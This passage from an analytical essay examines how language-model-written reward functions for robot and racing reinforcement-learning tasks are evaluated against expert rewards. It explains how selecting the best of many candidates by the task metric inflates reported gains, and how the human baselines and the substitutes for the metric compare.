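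Text2Reward reports that generated rewards performed as well as or better than expert rewards on 13 of the 17 tasks. They did better on four tasks, with faster learning on two and a higher success rate on the other two. The paper presents success rates as learning curves averaged over five training seeds, with no table of final values, so a reader can't calculate the average gap between generated and expert rewards.

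The count of 13 also combines the zero-shot and few-shot versions. Xie and colleagues do not specify how they counted, but if a ManiSkill2 task counted whenever either version matched the expert, the model had two chances at each task. Suppose each version had an independent 50 percent chance of matching the expert on each of the seven tasks. One version alone would match on 3.5 tasks on average, while at least one of the two would match on 5.25.

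Their setup for the main comparison also doesn't give the number of rewards the model wrote per task, or a rule for choosing which to report. Each reported reward may have been a single draw, which is the natural reading of "zero-shot", but the description doesn't rule out drawing several and keeping a good one. One sentence on this would have made the study much more useful as a test of unaided reward writing.

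The few-shot results are less informative about what a model can do without expert help, because the model probably copied weights from the expert reward in its prompt. In the published code, the expert reward for picking up a cube and moving it to a goal gives 5 for success and 1 for a grasp, while the model's reward gives 2.25 and 0.25. These values are swapped on a neighbouring task, lifting a cube, where the expert reward gives 2.25 and 0.25 and the model's gives 5 and 1. Xie and colleagues note that the model's reward for the first task resembles the expert's but has different weights, and they take this as a sign that language models can tune such numbers, but copying is a simpler explanation.

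Even the zero-shot version receives some information about how success is defined. Four of the seven ManiSkill2 instructions state when the task is complete. The one for turning on a tap includes "The task is finished when qpos of faucet handle is larger than target qpos", where qpos is the joint's position. The environment summary provides both quantities, so the model can write this condition directly into its reward. It is reasonable to give a reward designer a clear description of the goal, but an instruction this precise assumes that someone has already made the goal measurable.

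Xie and colleagues also tested six movements, including a backflip, on simulated walking and hopping robots. The zero-shot rewards led to success rates of 94 to 100 percent over 100 attempts at each movement. The researchers judged success by watching videos. These results show that the method can work without a coded metric, but no expert-written reward existed for comparison.

On a harder task, stacking one cube on another, we know that Xie and colleagues sampled three rewards from each of the zero-shot and few-shot versions. Neither version solved the task reliably at the first attempt. Two rounds of written feedback then brought the few-shot version from zero to almost complete success and helped the zero-shot version less. The people giving feedback could see videos and the learning curve but not the code. If that curve showed the success rate, as the paper's other learning curves do,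 F informed the revisions through the people who read it.

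## Estimating how much selection adds

When researchers train a policy on each of 16 candidate rewards and keep the candidate with the highest task metric score, the winner scores above the average candidate, probably both because it is a better reward than most of the others and because its training run was lucky.

The first part is a real gain for anyone who uses the reward. The second part is illusory and disappears on average when someone trains new policies on the same reward with fresh random seeds. Retraining, as in Eureka's final test, corrects the winner's score but doesn't remove the advantage of having many candidates to choose from.

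### The two gains as formulas

Suppose a model writes n candidate rewards independently. A candidate's true quality is its average score on the task metric over many training runs, and this varies between candidates with standard deviation s. Each candidate gets one training run, and its score differs from its true quality by a random error with standard deviation e. If true quality and error are both normally distributed, the scores have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²).

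The highest of n scores lies above the mean by m_n of these standard deviations on average, where m_n is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives an integral for such values, which for the maximum becomes

$$m_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the corresponding cumulative distribution function. The result is about 1.16 for 5 candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 2.43 for 80.

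Only part of the winner's lead is real. The variance of the scores consists of s² from real differences and e² from luck, so on average a fraction s²/(s² + e²) of any candidate's lead over the mean reflects its quality. Multiplying the expected lead by this fraction gives the true gain, and the rest is illusory:

$$\text{true gain} = m_n\,\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}} \qquad\qquad \text{illusory gain} = m_n\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

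In an invented example, a model's rewards for the cabinet task have a mean success rate of 0.40, with s = 0.15 and e = 0.10. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.18. With 16 candidates, the true gain is 1.77 × 0.0225 / 0.18, or 0.22, and the illusory gain is 1.77 × 0.01 / 0.18, or 0.10. The winning reward has a success rate of 0.72 in the search and averages 0.62 in fresh training runs.

| Candidates | Winner's score in the search | Winner's score after retraining |
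|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 16 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 80 | 0.84 | 0.70 |

Now suppose the expert's reward has a true success rate of 0.55. Only about 16 percent of the model's candidates are better, and a typical one is 15 points worse. The best of 16 still beats the expert's reward by 7 points after retraining, and the best of 80 beats it by 15. The model writes equally good rewards in each case, so the difference comes entirely from the number of candidates and the use of the task metric to choose among them.

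Researchers could reduce the effect of luck by training several policies per candidate. With 80 training runs, they could test 16 candidates five times each, which lowers e to 0.045. The winner's search score would then be only about 2 points too high, but its true success rate would be 0.65, compared with 0.70 for the best of 80 candidates tested once each. In this example, testing more candidates produces a better reward but also a more inflated search score, so a large overstatement does not mean that the search was badly designed.

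### The optimizer's curse

The illusory gain is an instance of a general problem that *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes for business decisions. A company that estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if no single estimate is biased.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the chosen option's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value. The company chooses the option with the highest estimate, so the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. The chosen option's true value is at most that of the truly best option. Its estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the truly best option, which averages zero. The proof does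 not assume a normal distribution or independence between the options.

Smith and Winkler began with the extreme case in which all options are equally good (s = 0), so the entire gain is illusory. The expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations with three options, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten. It is smaller when the options really differ in quality or when their errors are positively correlated. For example, if every candidate's policy is tested from the same unusually easy starting positions, all the scores rise together and the luck does not affect which candidate wins.

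Someone who only wants good outcomes can do well by picking the option with the highest score, even if that score is inflated. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomized experiments, distinguishes this choice from predicting how well the chosen option will perform. In the example above, the highest-scoring option is the best available choice, because a higher score always means higher expected quality. The inflated score is a problem when researchers report it as the reward's performance.

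Hu and Tang (2026) derive the same two formulas in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* and test them on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of its instructions. Hu and Tang used one set of questions to pick the best version and a separate set to measure how much of its lead over the round's average was real. The normal model predicted the real fraction with an average error of 0.064 across nine settings. When the selection set had 16 questions, between 1 and 51 percent of the chosen version's lead was real, compared with 69 percent in the cabinet example.

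This supports the formulas as a description of selection, but the percentages can't be applied to reward design. Applying the formulas to a reward search requires knowing s and e for that search. Training several policies on each of a few candidates would give rough estimates of both.

The curse can also persist after retraining if the final test has its own selection step. Eureka's final test keeps the best of ten snapshots for every method, which adds more to scores that fluctuate more. Ma and colleagues note that training curves on the two-handed tasks were less smooth for Eureka's rewards than for the human ones, possibly because the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the human rewards. Suppose that late in training, snapshot scores vary independently and normally, with a standard deviation of 5 points under Eureka's reward and 2 points under the expert's. Taking the best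 of ten would then add about 7.7 points to Eureka's score and 3.1 to the expert's. The real effect may be much smaller, but the rule may still favor Eureka.

### When most candidates fail

The normal model assumes that quality varies smoothly, but some tasks are closer to all-or-nothing. The policy mostly succeeds if the robot learns to grasp the handle and scores zero otherwise.

Suppose again that one candidate in ten works, so at least one of 16 works in 81 percent of searches. If a working reward leads to 90 percent success, a single draw averages 9 percent and the best of 16 averages 73 percent. An expert's reward with 70 percent success would do better than nine in ten of the model's rewards, but worse than the selected reward in 81 percent of searches.

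Almost all of this gain is real. If a successful reward works reliably, training with it again on fresh seeds will give about the same result. Retraining the winner many times can therefore produce tight error bars while providing very little information about the typical reward.

Ma and colleagues apply this reasoning to bugs, pointing out that the chance of every candidate in a round being buggy falls exponentially with the size of the round. The same is true of rewards that run but teach the wrong thing. If only one reward in a hundred worked, the best of 16 independent draws would work 15 percent of the time, the best of 80 would work 55 percent, and the best of 400 would work 98 percent. A model can therefore appear to solve a task reliably even if its individual attempts almost always fail. These figures don't describe Eureka itself, because its 400 candidates per task were not independent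 draws.

### Limits of the arithmetic

Success rates must lie between 0 and 1, but a normal distribution has no limits. With 400 independent candidates, the cabinet example gives an average search score of 0.94, and in some searches the winning score under the formula would exceed 1. On a real task, many candidates might reach the maximum score. The task metric wouldn't distinguish them, and a larger search wouldn't raise the best score.

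Outright failures also distort the formulas, because a few candidates that score zero increase s without making it easier to choose among the good ones. In Hu and Tang's data, occasional disastrous rewrites made the normal model overstate how much of the winner's lead was real. Using the actual distribution of effects instead reduced the error from 0.064 to 0.034.

The formulas also assume that candidates are independent, which is only plausible within a single round. In later rounds, the model revises a reward that has already won, so the candidates start from a better position but may resemble one another more. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests that later rounds mainly adjust the weights of existing reward terms, which would explain the diminishing returns it finds from further rounds. If so, s shrinks over the search, and a larger share of the choices is due to luck.

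Luck in an early round can also block later progress, because Eureka keeps the highest search score from any round. In the cabinet example, the first round's winner has a score of 0.72 and a true success rate of 0.62. A later reward with a true success rate of 0.68 is better, but it replaces the winner only if its training run scores at least 4 points above its average. With e = 0.10, this happens about a third of the time. Hu and Tang call this effect lock-in and found a pattern consistent with it, although their experiments did not isolate it as the cause.

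### What published searches show

Success rates within a round can vary widely. In the button-pressing round in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, eight rewards led to success rates from 0 to 89 percent. The highest and lowest of eight draws from a normal distribution are about 2.85 standard deviations apart on average, so the standard deviation in this round was very roughly 31 points, compared with 18 in the cabinet example.

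Each of the eight rewards had one training run, so the spread in their scores combines s and e. If the remaining scores were distributed symmetrically, the mean would be about 45 percent. A retrained winner would then average about 84 percent if training noise were 10 points, and about 71 percent if it were 20 points. In both cases, most of the winner's lead is real. The paper uses this round to illustrate the method, and other rounds may look quite different because one round on one task is a small sample.

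The Eureka study gives indirect evidence about GPT-4's unselected rewards. It plots the average performance of the best reward found so far after each round. On both benchmarks, the curve starts below the human rewards, even though its first point is already the best of 16 candidates, or of 80 if the curve also takes the maximum over the five searches. The curve rises above the human rewards in later rounds.

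A typical reward from the first round must have been worse than the selected one, so GPT-4's first attempts, averaged over the tasks, were worse than the human rewards by more than the curve suggests. This holds even if the researchers didn't retrain the selected rewards before plotting them, since skipping that step would only have made the first point look better. The curve can't show how much worse the typical reward was, or whether it beat the human reward on particular tasks.

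The search score of the best reward so far can never fall, and it would tend to rise even if GPT-4 ignored all feedback and kept writing first drafts. In the cabinet example, drawing 16 fresh candidates in each of five rounds would raise the best reward's true success rate from 0.62 in the first round to 0.66, 0.68, 0.69 and then 0.70. Ma and colleagues nevertheless present the rise of the curve as evidence that Eureka consistently improves its rewards.

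Eureka therefore reports a better test, in which GPT-4 wrote 32 rewards in one round with no revision. On both benchmarks, the best of these performed worse than Eureka's best reward after two rounds of 16. More draws alone can't explain the curve's whole rise, so revising an earlier winner must have helped.

The test doesn't separate GPT-4's skill at revision from the effect of selecting twice. Suppose that in the cabinet example, the second round's rewards scatter around the first winner's true success rate of 0.62 as widely as the first round's scattered around 0.40. Half of the revisions would make the reward worse, but the best of the new 16 would still reach 0.84 on average, compared with 0.66 for the best of 32 first drafts. Random changes to the reward could produce the same advantage, as they do in genetic programming. A version of Eureka that revised a randomly chosen reward from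 the first round would help distinguish the two explanations.

In Hu and Tang's experiments, models usually improved on a one-sentence starting instruction, but after that only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites beat the version they replaced. Random scatter around the current version would have produced improvements about half the time. Selection was therefore needed to pick out the few useful changes among many harmful ones. Reward revision may go better because the model receives detailed feedback on training, but a curve that tracks only the best reward so far doesn't show the failed revisions.

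*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* varied the round size more systematically. It ran Eureka on ten robot-arm tasks with 80 candidates per search, generated in rounds of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 80. A single round of 80 has no feedback, so its result comes entirely from writing first drafts and using the task metric to pick one. A search with rounds of one consists of 80 successive revisions.

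After 16 candidates, the arrangement made no clear difference on seven of the ten tasks. Existing methods already solved six of those seven almost completely, which left little room for any arrangement to do better, so this result does not show that feedback is useless. Among the four tasks with room for improvement, a single round of 16 did worst on three: opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object. The fourth, pushing an object, showed the opposite trend, but the difference was within the variation between seeds.

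One large round caught up when it used all 80 candidates, scoring 0.01 higher on average than five rounds of 16, the arrangement in the original Eureka study (95 percent confidence interval about 0 to 0.02). On the three hardest tasks, it scored 0.04 higher (interval −0.02 to 0.10). On these benchmarks, feedback seems to have helped the search find a good reward with fewer candidates, while selecting from a large enough batch of first drafts did about as well.

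This result is hard to reconcile with Ma and colleagues' claim that evolutionary search is "indispensable" to Eureka's performance, but the two studies differ. Eureka's two-handed tasks are harder, so good first drafts may be much rarer. The main experiments in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used Claude Opus 5, a far more recent model than GPT-4. The scores in its sweep are the highest found during each search, without retraining, so they include illusory gains that may vary with the arrangement.

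In the same benchmark, CARD, which trains one reward at a time, used about a tenth as many simulation steps as the other methods. It performed worse, but by less than the researchers expected from such a large difference in training. The slow growth of m_n predicts such diminishing returns, since going from 4 candidates to 40 only raises it from 1.03 to 2.16. Even CARD's results don't show what a model can do without the task metric, because its feedback includes success rates.

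None of these data compare the average score of single-draw rewards with the score of the human reward. The Eureka curve shows only that GPT-4's typical first attempt was below the human level on average. Text2Reward comes closer, but doesn't specify whether its rewards were single draws. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* reports that the average candidate fails, but that result doesn't compare the candidates with an expert's reward.

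The allocation sweep produced half of the data needed for the missing comparison. The first candidate in every run is a single draw made before any feedback or selection, and each of the ten tasks has several runs. Averaging the scores of those first candidates and training policies on each task's reference reward, with the same learning algorithm and number of steps, would show how the model's unselected rewards compare with the human ones.

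## Checking the human side of the comparison

Comparing a model's average first draft with the reference reward would remove selection only from the model's side, because the reference reward is probably not a first draft. In the invented cabinet example, the model's rewards averaged 0.40 and the expert's reward scored 0.55, but the best of five model rewards also scored 0.55 after retraining. An expert whose drafts were no better than the model's could therefore have reached 0.55 by trying five and keeping the one with the highest task metric score.

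To judge how strong a human baseline is, a reader needs to know who wrote the reward, for what purpose, for which learning algorithm, and after how much trial and error.

### Where reference rewards come from

Ma and colleagues take the reference rewards in their benchmarks to represent expert-level design because active reinforcement-learning researchers wrote them for tasks they had designed themselves. This is a reason to trust the researchers' expertise, but we can't infer from it how long they worked on each reward or how good they needed it to be.

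Benchmark authors want tasks for comparing learning algorithms. They need a reward that makes learning possible, but a task that every algorithm solves perfectly is of little use. They may therefore stop improving a reward long before it is the best they could write. The human-written reward for the kettle task, with its 11 percent success rate, may be an example.

However, these authors probably had information GPT-4 lacked. The benchmarks supplied both the reference rewards and the task metrics, so whoever wrote the DoorCloseInward reward presumably knew which way the door had to move. GPT-4 had only a misleading description and, after the first round, the scores of its earlier attempts.

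Some human baselines have a better-documented history. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from Eureka's, compares its racing agents with GT Sophy, which outraces top human players. Reinforcement-learning experts and game designers had refined GT Sophy's reward over time, and the paper prints it in an appendix. The paper describes its own agents as "competitive with" GT Sophy, a weaker claim than Eureka's. The stronger baseline may not be the reason, because the search also had to work without a task metric. The "human expert" in the comparison is a driver with over 25 years of experience in the game series, not someone who writes rewards.

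### The unrecorded human search

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied how experts usually write rewards. They surveyed 24 practitioners from two companies and two US universities, all of whom had designed a reward in the past year. Twenty-two of them, or 92 percent, had refined their most recent reward by trial and error. Fifteen had drawn on a reward that someone else had written. To evaluate their drafts, 18 had watched the agent's behaviour after training and 15 had plotted a performance metric. (Respondents could choose several answers.)

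The people who wrote the reference rewards probably worked in a similar way, so those rewards had already been through some selection. Comparing 400 candidates with one therefore overstates the difference in search effort, though nobody knows by how much. The designers may also have been aiming for something different. If they watched their agents, they could reject a reward that produced a fast but clumsy gait, and the reward they kept could then score lower on a metric that measures only speed. Eureka's search, by contrast, used the same metric as the final test.

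Ma and colleagues also cite the survey for the claim that 89 percent of respondents considered their own rewards suboptimal. The nearest figure in the published responses is lower and concerns suboptimal behaviour after training rather than respondents' opinions of their rewards. Four of the 24 said they had not seen such behaviour, so at most 20, or 83 percent, had. Most of the answer options described how the designer responded. Thirteen had changed the reward because learning had stalled, seven had closed a loophole in the reward, and 11 had changed the algorithm or its settings. Designers found and responded to these problems during development, so the survey is poor evidence that finished rewards are bad.

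### Goals that the metric leaves out

A human reward can score lower on the task metric because it encourages something the metric doesn't measure. Ma and colleagues ran Eureka on a second simulated humanoid, the MuJoCo one from OpenAI Gym. The task metric F was forward velocity. The humanoid trained with Eureka's reward scored 7.68 and the one trained with the official human reward scored 5.92, so Eureka's ran about 30 percent faster.

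If the official reward also rewards staying upright or penalises energy use, part of this gap reflects a difference in goals. Suppose a reference reward equals speed, plus 3 times the fraction of time spent upright, minus an energy penalty. A steady runner with a speed of 6, always upright and with an energy penalty of 1, scores 8. A lurching runner with a speed of 8, upright 60 percent of the time and with an energy penalty of 3, scores 6.8. The steady runner therefore scores higher on the reference reward but lower on F.

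A reader can check by comparing each term in the reference reward's code with F. The Eureka study offers some indirect evidence, because Ma and colleagues modelled the ready-made terms for their Language to Rewards baseline on the human rewards, with a few exceptions. For the quadcopter, these terms cover upright alignment, speed and spin as well as position, while F measures only the distance from the target. For the Isaac Gym humanoid, they cover torso height and heading, while F measures only progress. So the human rewards for these tasks probably contain similar terms.

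An extra term does not prove that the designer had an extra goal. Keeping the torso high may help the humanoid learn to run, just as a bonus for gripping the handle helps the arm learn to open the cabinet. Researchers could get some idea of which is the case by scoring both policies with the human reference reward as well as with F. If Eureka's policy scores higher on both, the reference reward was hard to learn from. If it scores higher on F but lower on the reference reward, the two rewards favoured different behaviour, and F agreed more closely with Eureka's.

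This problem is probably smaller on the two-handed tasks, where F is mostly a simple success test. For example, the human reward for the kettle task gave credit for gripping and pouring, so hidden goals are unlikely to explain its low success rate.

Ma and colleagues also measured how closely Eureka's rewards resemble the human ones on the Isaac Gym tasks by correlating the two rewards' values across all steps of a training run. The correlations were mostly weak and occasionally negative, even where Eureka's rewards did better on F. They conclude that Eureka can discover new design principles that may run counter to human intuition. The correlation would also be lower if the two rewards had different goals or guided the agent to the same goal in different ways.

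The length of the human reward's code can also be a warning sign. *Text2Touch* (2025), a study of robot hands that manipulate objects by touch, generated 2,000 rewards with five language models and selected one per model. The selected rewards outperformed the human baseline with about a tenth as many environment variables and a quarter as many lines of code. The human reward may have been needlessly complicated, but when the gap is this large, a reader should find out what the extra variables were for.

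### Settings tuned for the human rewards

The Eureka study clearly favours the experts in one respect, because it used PPO settings that the benchmark designers had tuned for the human rewards. A generated reward could fail merely because its values were too large or too small for those settings.

The search removes much of this handicap. Eureka scored every candidate under the same PPO settings that fit the human reward, so it kept rewards that happened to suit those settings too. A reward sampled once, without selection, would face the full handicap.

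The human reward can also be the one at a disadvantage, if researchers take it from an old benchmark and train on it with a new algorithm. Booth and colleagues investigated how much such changes matter. They call a reward r₁ overfit to a training setup D₁ if some other reward r₂ does worse in that setup but better over a wider range of setups D:

$$F_{D_1}(r_1) > F_{D_1}(r_2) \quad \text{but} \quad F_{D}(r_1) < F_{D}(r_2)$$

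Here F_D(r) is the average task metric score of agents that learn from r in the setups D.

The researchers used a version of the food-and-water grid from Singh and colleagues, where a reward is four numbers, one per combination of hunger and thirst. They excluded rewards that obviously expressed the wrong task, which left 5,196. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a simple learning algorithm, then repeated this with different discount factors and learning rates. The discount factor determines how much the agent values later rewards, and the learning rate determines how strongly each experience changes its estimates. In a separate experiment, they trained agents on 107 rewards written by people, using four different algorithms.

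They then ranked the rewards by F in each setup and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

| Setups compared | Rewards | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
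| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |

Ignoring ties, two rankings put a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of reward pairs in the same order, where τ is Kendall's rank correlation. With a τ of 0.07, the better of two rewards at a discount factor of 0.99 is also the better one at 0.8 about 54 percent of the time.

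In the most extreme case among the algorithms, one reward averaged 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C over ten runs each. The researchers had picked this reward because the difference was large, so some of the difference was probably luck. In 30 further runs, the averages were still very far apart, at about 139,000 and 15,000.

The rankings cover thousands of rewards, many of them mediocre, and the best may be more robust. When the researchers retested the top rewards with 1,000 runs each, the top reward at a discount factor of 0.99 was also about as good as the top reward at 0.5, and better than the top reward at 0.8. But it fell well behind the best alternative when they raised the learning rate to 0.25. The experiments are also a limited guide to robotics because they use one small grid and add up F over all of training, so a reward that leads to a good policy slowly gets a low score.

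A poor result for a reference reward means little if the researchers trained on it with an algorithm, settings or a number of steps that its author never used. Eureka's main experiments avoid this problem, but for the MuJoCo humanoid, Ma and colleagues do not specify whether the training settings suited the official reward.

### Thirty experts with an hour each

Booth and colleagues also observed 30 people designing a reward for the same grid. Participants had 55 minutes to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and had to train at least three agents. They received $40, plus $10 if their submission ranked in the top ten on F. The software plotted F during every training run, so participants could use the task metric to choose among rewards, as Eureka does. On average, each participant tried 4.1 different rewards.

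To find out whether a submitted reward expressed the task, the researchers computed an approximately optimal policy for it and checked whether this policy did as well on F as the optimal policy for F. A reward that failed this test would have misled even a perfect learner. 83 percent of the rewards passed when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47 percent passed when they were in opposite corners.

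Most of these failures had a common cause. Twenty-five of the 30 participants ranked the four states from best to worst and assigned numbers to match, and few thought about how rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for the reverse and −1 for being both. An agent can then stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 per step.

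Going to eat yields less reward. In the longest layout of the smaller grid, the food is nine steps from the water. A lucky trip yields about 2.7 on the way out, 10 from roughly ten steps of eating, and −9 on the thirsty walk back. The total is 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. The agent also has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty at each step, so about 60 percent of trips fail before it reaches the food.

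Booth and colleagues report that 68 percent of participants (15 of 22) overfitted their rewards. This figure is probably too high. They counted a participant as overfitting if any of their earlier rewards clearly beat the submitted one with any of three standard algorithms. Several earlier rewards and three algorithms give many chances for that to happen. The test also ignored the participant's own algorithm and settings, so it can't distinguish a reward overfitted to that setup from one that was a bad choice in general. When the researchers averaged over the three algorithms instead, the share fell to 46 percent.

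The study makes it plausible that some reference rewards are poor, even when their authors could see the task metric, but it does not show how many. Most participants were students, and passing an in-depth course on reinforcement learning was enough to qualify as an expert. Benchmark authors were working on their own tasks and could take much longer than an hour.

The study also did not test a language model under the same conditions. A brief search found no study that gave human designers and a model the same number of training runs, or that timed both. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) treats time as an outcome, but its 11 practitioners chose between existing rewards and did not write any. It tested a tool that measures how well a reward agrees with a domain expert's preferences. Without a matched comparison, beating a reference reward shows only that the search found a better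 reward than the one the benchmark happened to include.

### Starting from the human reward

Ma and colleagues also tested whether Eureka benefits from starting with a human reward. They picked several two-handed tasks on which the human rewards ranged from good to poor relative to Eureka's. In each search, the human reward replaced GPT-4's first batch. GPT-4 then received the usual summary of training and revised the reward in later rounds. On every one of these tasks, the result beat both the human reward and ordinary Eureka.

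The win over the human reward is unsurprising because the search starts from that reward and uses F to look for something better, so apart from noise it can hardly end up worse. The win over ordinary Eureka is more informative, since both versions select with F and the ordinary one tries at least as many rewards if both run for five rounds. It suggests that one human reward was a better starting point than the best of GPT-4's 16 first drafts, even on tasks where policies trained on the human reward did badly.

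Ma and colleagues propose that human designers generally know which quantities matter but are less skilled at turning them into a reward. The one-hour study fits this explanation, because its participants understood the task but chose numbers that combined into a poor reward. The kettle reward also fits, since it used sensible quantities but worked poorly for learning the task. Alternatively, the human reward may have conveyed part of the task metric. Its author probably knew how the benchmark defined success, so the code may have given GPT-4 information about the goal that the task description left out.

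*PCGRLLM* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write rewards for agents that design game levels, starting from an empty template instead of a human reward. It reports performance comparable to humans'. Some versions of the search use a fitness score to choose which reward to revise, so the model's side of the comparison again had help from a metric.

Eureka's runs that start from human rewards don't isolate GPT-4's contribution to the improvement. A control would start from the same human reward, change its weights and thresholds at random, and use F to pick the best of an equal number of attempts. If the control did nearly as well, most of the improvement would be due to the human's choice of quantities and the selection by F.

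## Selecting rewards without the task metric

A control that randomly changes a human reward still needs the task metric, F, to pick the best version, and a new task may not have one. Researchers have tried four substitutes for F: people who compare videos of the trained policies, a model that compares them, a model that scores them subtask by subtask, and a model that writes its own metric.

### People compare videos

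In *REvolve*, GPT-4 writes 16 rewards per round, and a policy trains on each. Ten evaluators then compare 20 pairs of video clips each. The chess-style rating system starts every reward at 1500. When the policies of rewards A and B meet in a comparison, the system uses their ratings, σ, to compute the expected result for A:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(\sigma_B-\sigma_A)/400}}$$

It then adds 32 × (result − E_A) to A's rating, where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. A reward rated 1600 gains 11.5 points for beating one rated 1500 and drops 20.5 for losing to it.

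REvolve keeps more candidate rewards than Eureka. It divides the rewards into 13 groups and keeps a new one if its rating is at least its group's average. GPT-4 then changes one term in one of the kept rewards or combines terms from two of them. The evaluators also tick boxes for what was good or bad about the behaviour, and GPT-4 receives this feedback.

A seven-round search takes 1,400 comparisons. With clips of 30 to 40 seconds, that is about 14 hours of viewing if people watch the clips side by side, or 27 hours if they watch them one after the other.

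The researchers tested REvolve on driving a car, running with a humanoid and opening a door with a robot hand. They also built REvolve Auto, which uses a hand-written metric instead of the evaluators' choices and training statistics instead of their comments. Eureka likewise had a version with human feedback and an automatic one. At the end, a new group of evaluators compared the best policies from each method, which produced these ratings:

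| Method | Selected by | Driving | Humanoid | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REvolve | People | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve Auto | Metric | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka | People | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka Auto | Metric | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert reward | (see below) | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

Under the formula, REvolve's 46-point lead over REvolve Auto in driving means evaluators would prefer REvolve about 57 percent of the time. Its 178-point lead over the expert's reward corresponds to 74 percent.

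This test favours the methods that used human choices during the search, just as a test on F favours Eureka. More surprisingly, these methods also scored higher on the hand-written metric, even though the automatic versions had used that metric for selection.

One likely reason is that the comments describe what GPT-4 should fix, whereas the humanoid metric is simply average speed, or zero if the robot falls before the end. The experiment changed the ranking and the feedback together, so it can't separate their effects. It also used only two random seeds. The researchers plot the metric score of the "best-performing" policy in each round without specifying whether that policy was chosen by people or by its metric score. If it was chosen by its score, F was still used to select the reported policies.

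GPT-4 also received some information about F through the task description. The driving prompt specifies a speed between 9.0 and 10.5 metres per second, the target range in the hand-written metric.

The researchers tried 17 settings of the four weights in the expert's driving reward and kept the one with the highest score on the task metric F, 0.653, compared with 0.603 for equal weights. The driving comparison is therefore between an expert reward selected using F and a REvolve reward selected by people. However, REvolve's reward came from a pool of about 112 with different terms, while the search for the expert's reward varied only the weights.

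### A model compares races

The Gran Turismo study by Ma and colleagues removes most of the human comparisons. The task is to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship".

In each of four rounds, GPT-4o writes ten rewards and a filter chooses five for training. GPT-4.1 then receives driving data and video for each pair of trained agents and states which is better. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes this as two steps, in which one model describes the clips and another chooses between them. Five agents make ten pairs. The system turns the ten choices into scores b using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that agent i beats agent j is

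$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{b_i}}{e^{b_i}+e^{b_j}}$$

This has the same form as REvolve's rating formula, but the scores are fitted to all the results at once, so the order of the comparisons doesn't matter. The reward with the highest score goes to the next round. One of the authors watches the agent trained on that reward and writes comments for GPT-4o.

The filter gives each new reward a score between −1 and 1, which is the number of earlier preferences the reward agrees with minus the number it disagrees with, divided by the total. This score was clearly better than guessing only after about 100 preferences. A search had no preferences in the first round and 30 by the last, so the filter probably contributed little.

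To test the judge, the researchers asked ten people who knew the game to compare pairs of agents from the searches. Two people agreed with each other 78.5 percent of the time, and the judge agreed with people 74.1 percent of the time. The judge's improvement over the 50 percent expected from guessing was therefore about 85 percent as large as the improvement between two people. With only the simulator's driving data, the judge's agreement was 71.5 percent, and with only video it was 63.0 percent, so much of its accuracy came from the simulator's data.

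The final agents raced from last place against 19 built-in opponents. Any agent that exceeded limits on collision time or time off the track counted as finishing last. The researchers set the limits at the worst values among five GT Sophy agents. They ran ten searches with each version of the system:

| Version | Who selects | Who comments | Within the limits | Better than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
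| Full system | Model | Person | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round | Nobody | Person | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| No human feedback | Model | Model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The model's choices may have helped, but a difference of 3 successes to 1 in ten searches could easily be chance. The person's comments made a clearer difference. Without them, seven of the ten final agents broke the limits, even though the same kind of judge chose the rewards. A fully automatic substitute for F did not work reliably here. The person who commented was also one of the study's authors and may have known how the final test would measure fouls.

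If the full system's rewards were as good as GT Sophy's, about half of the ten searches should have beaten GT Sophy. The best search averaged 243 metres behind the leading car, compared with 318 metres for GT Sophy, but there was no way to identify that search without the final test.

The researchers also asked for two behaviours that nobody had trained in the game before, racing in reverse and drifting as much as possible. People who watched the results judged that one search was enough for each. There was no expert reward to compare with, but a method without F is most useful for this kind of task.

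### A model scores subtasks

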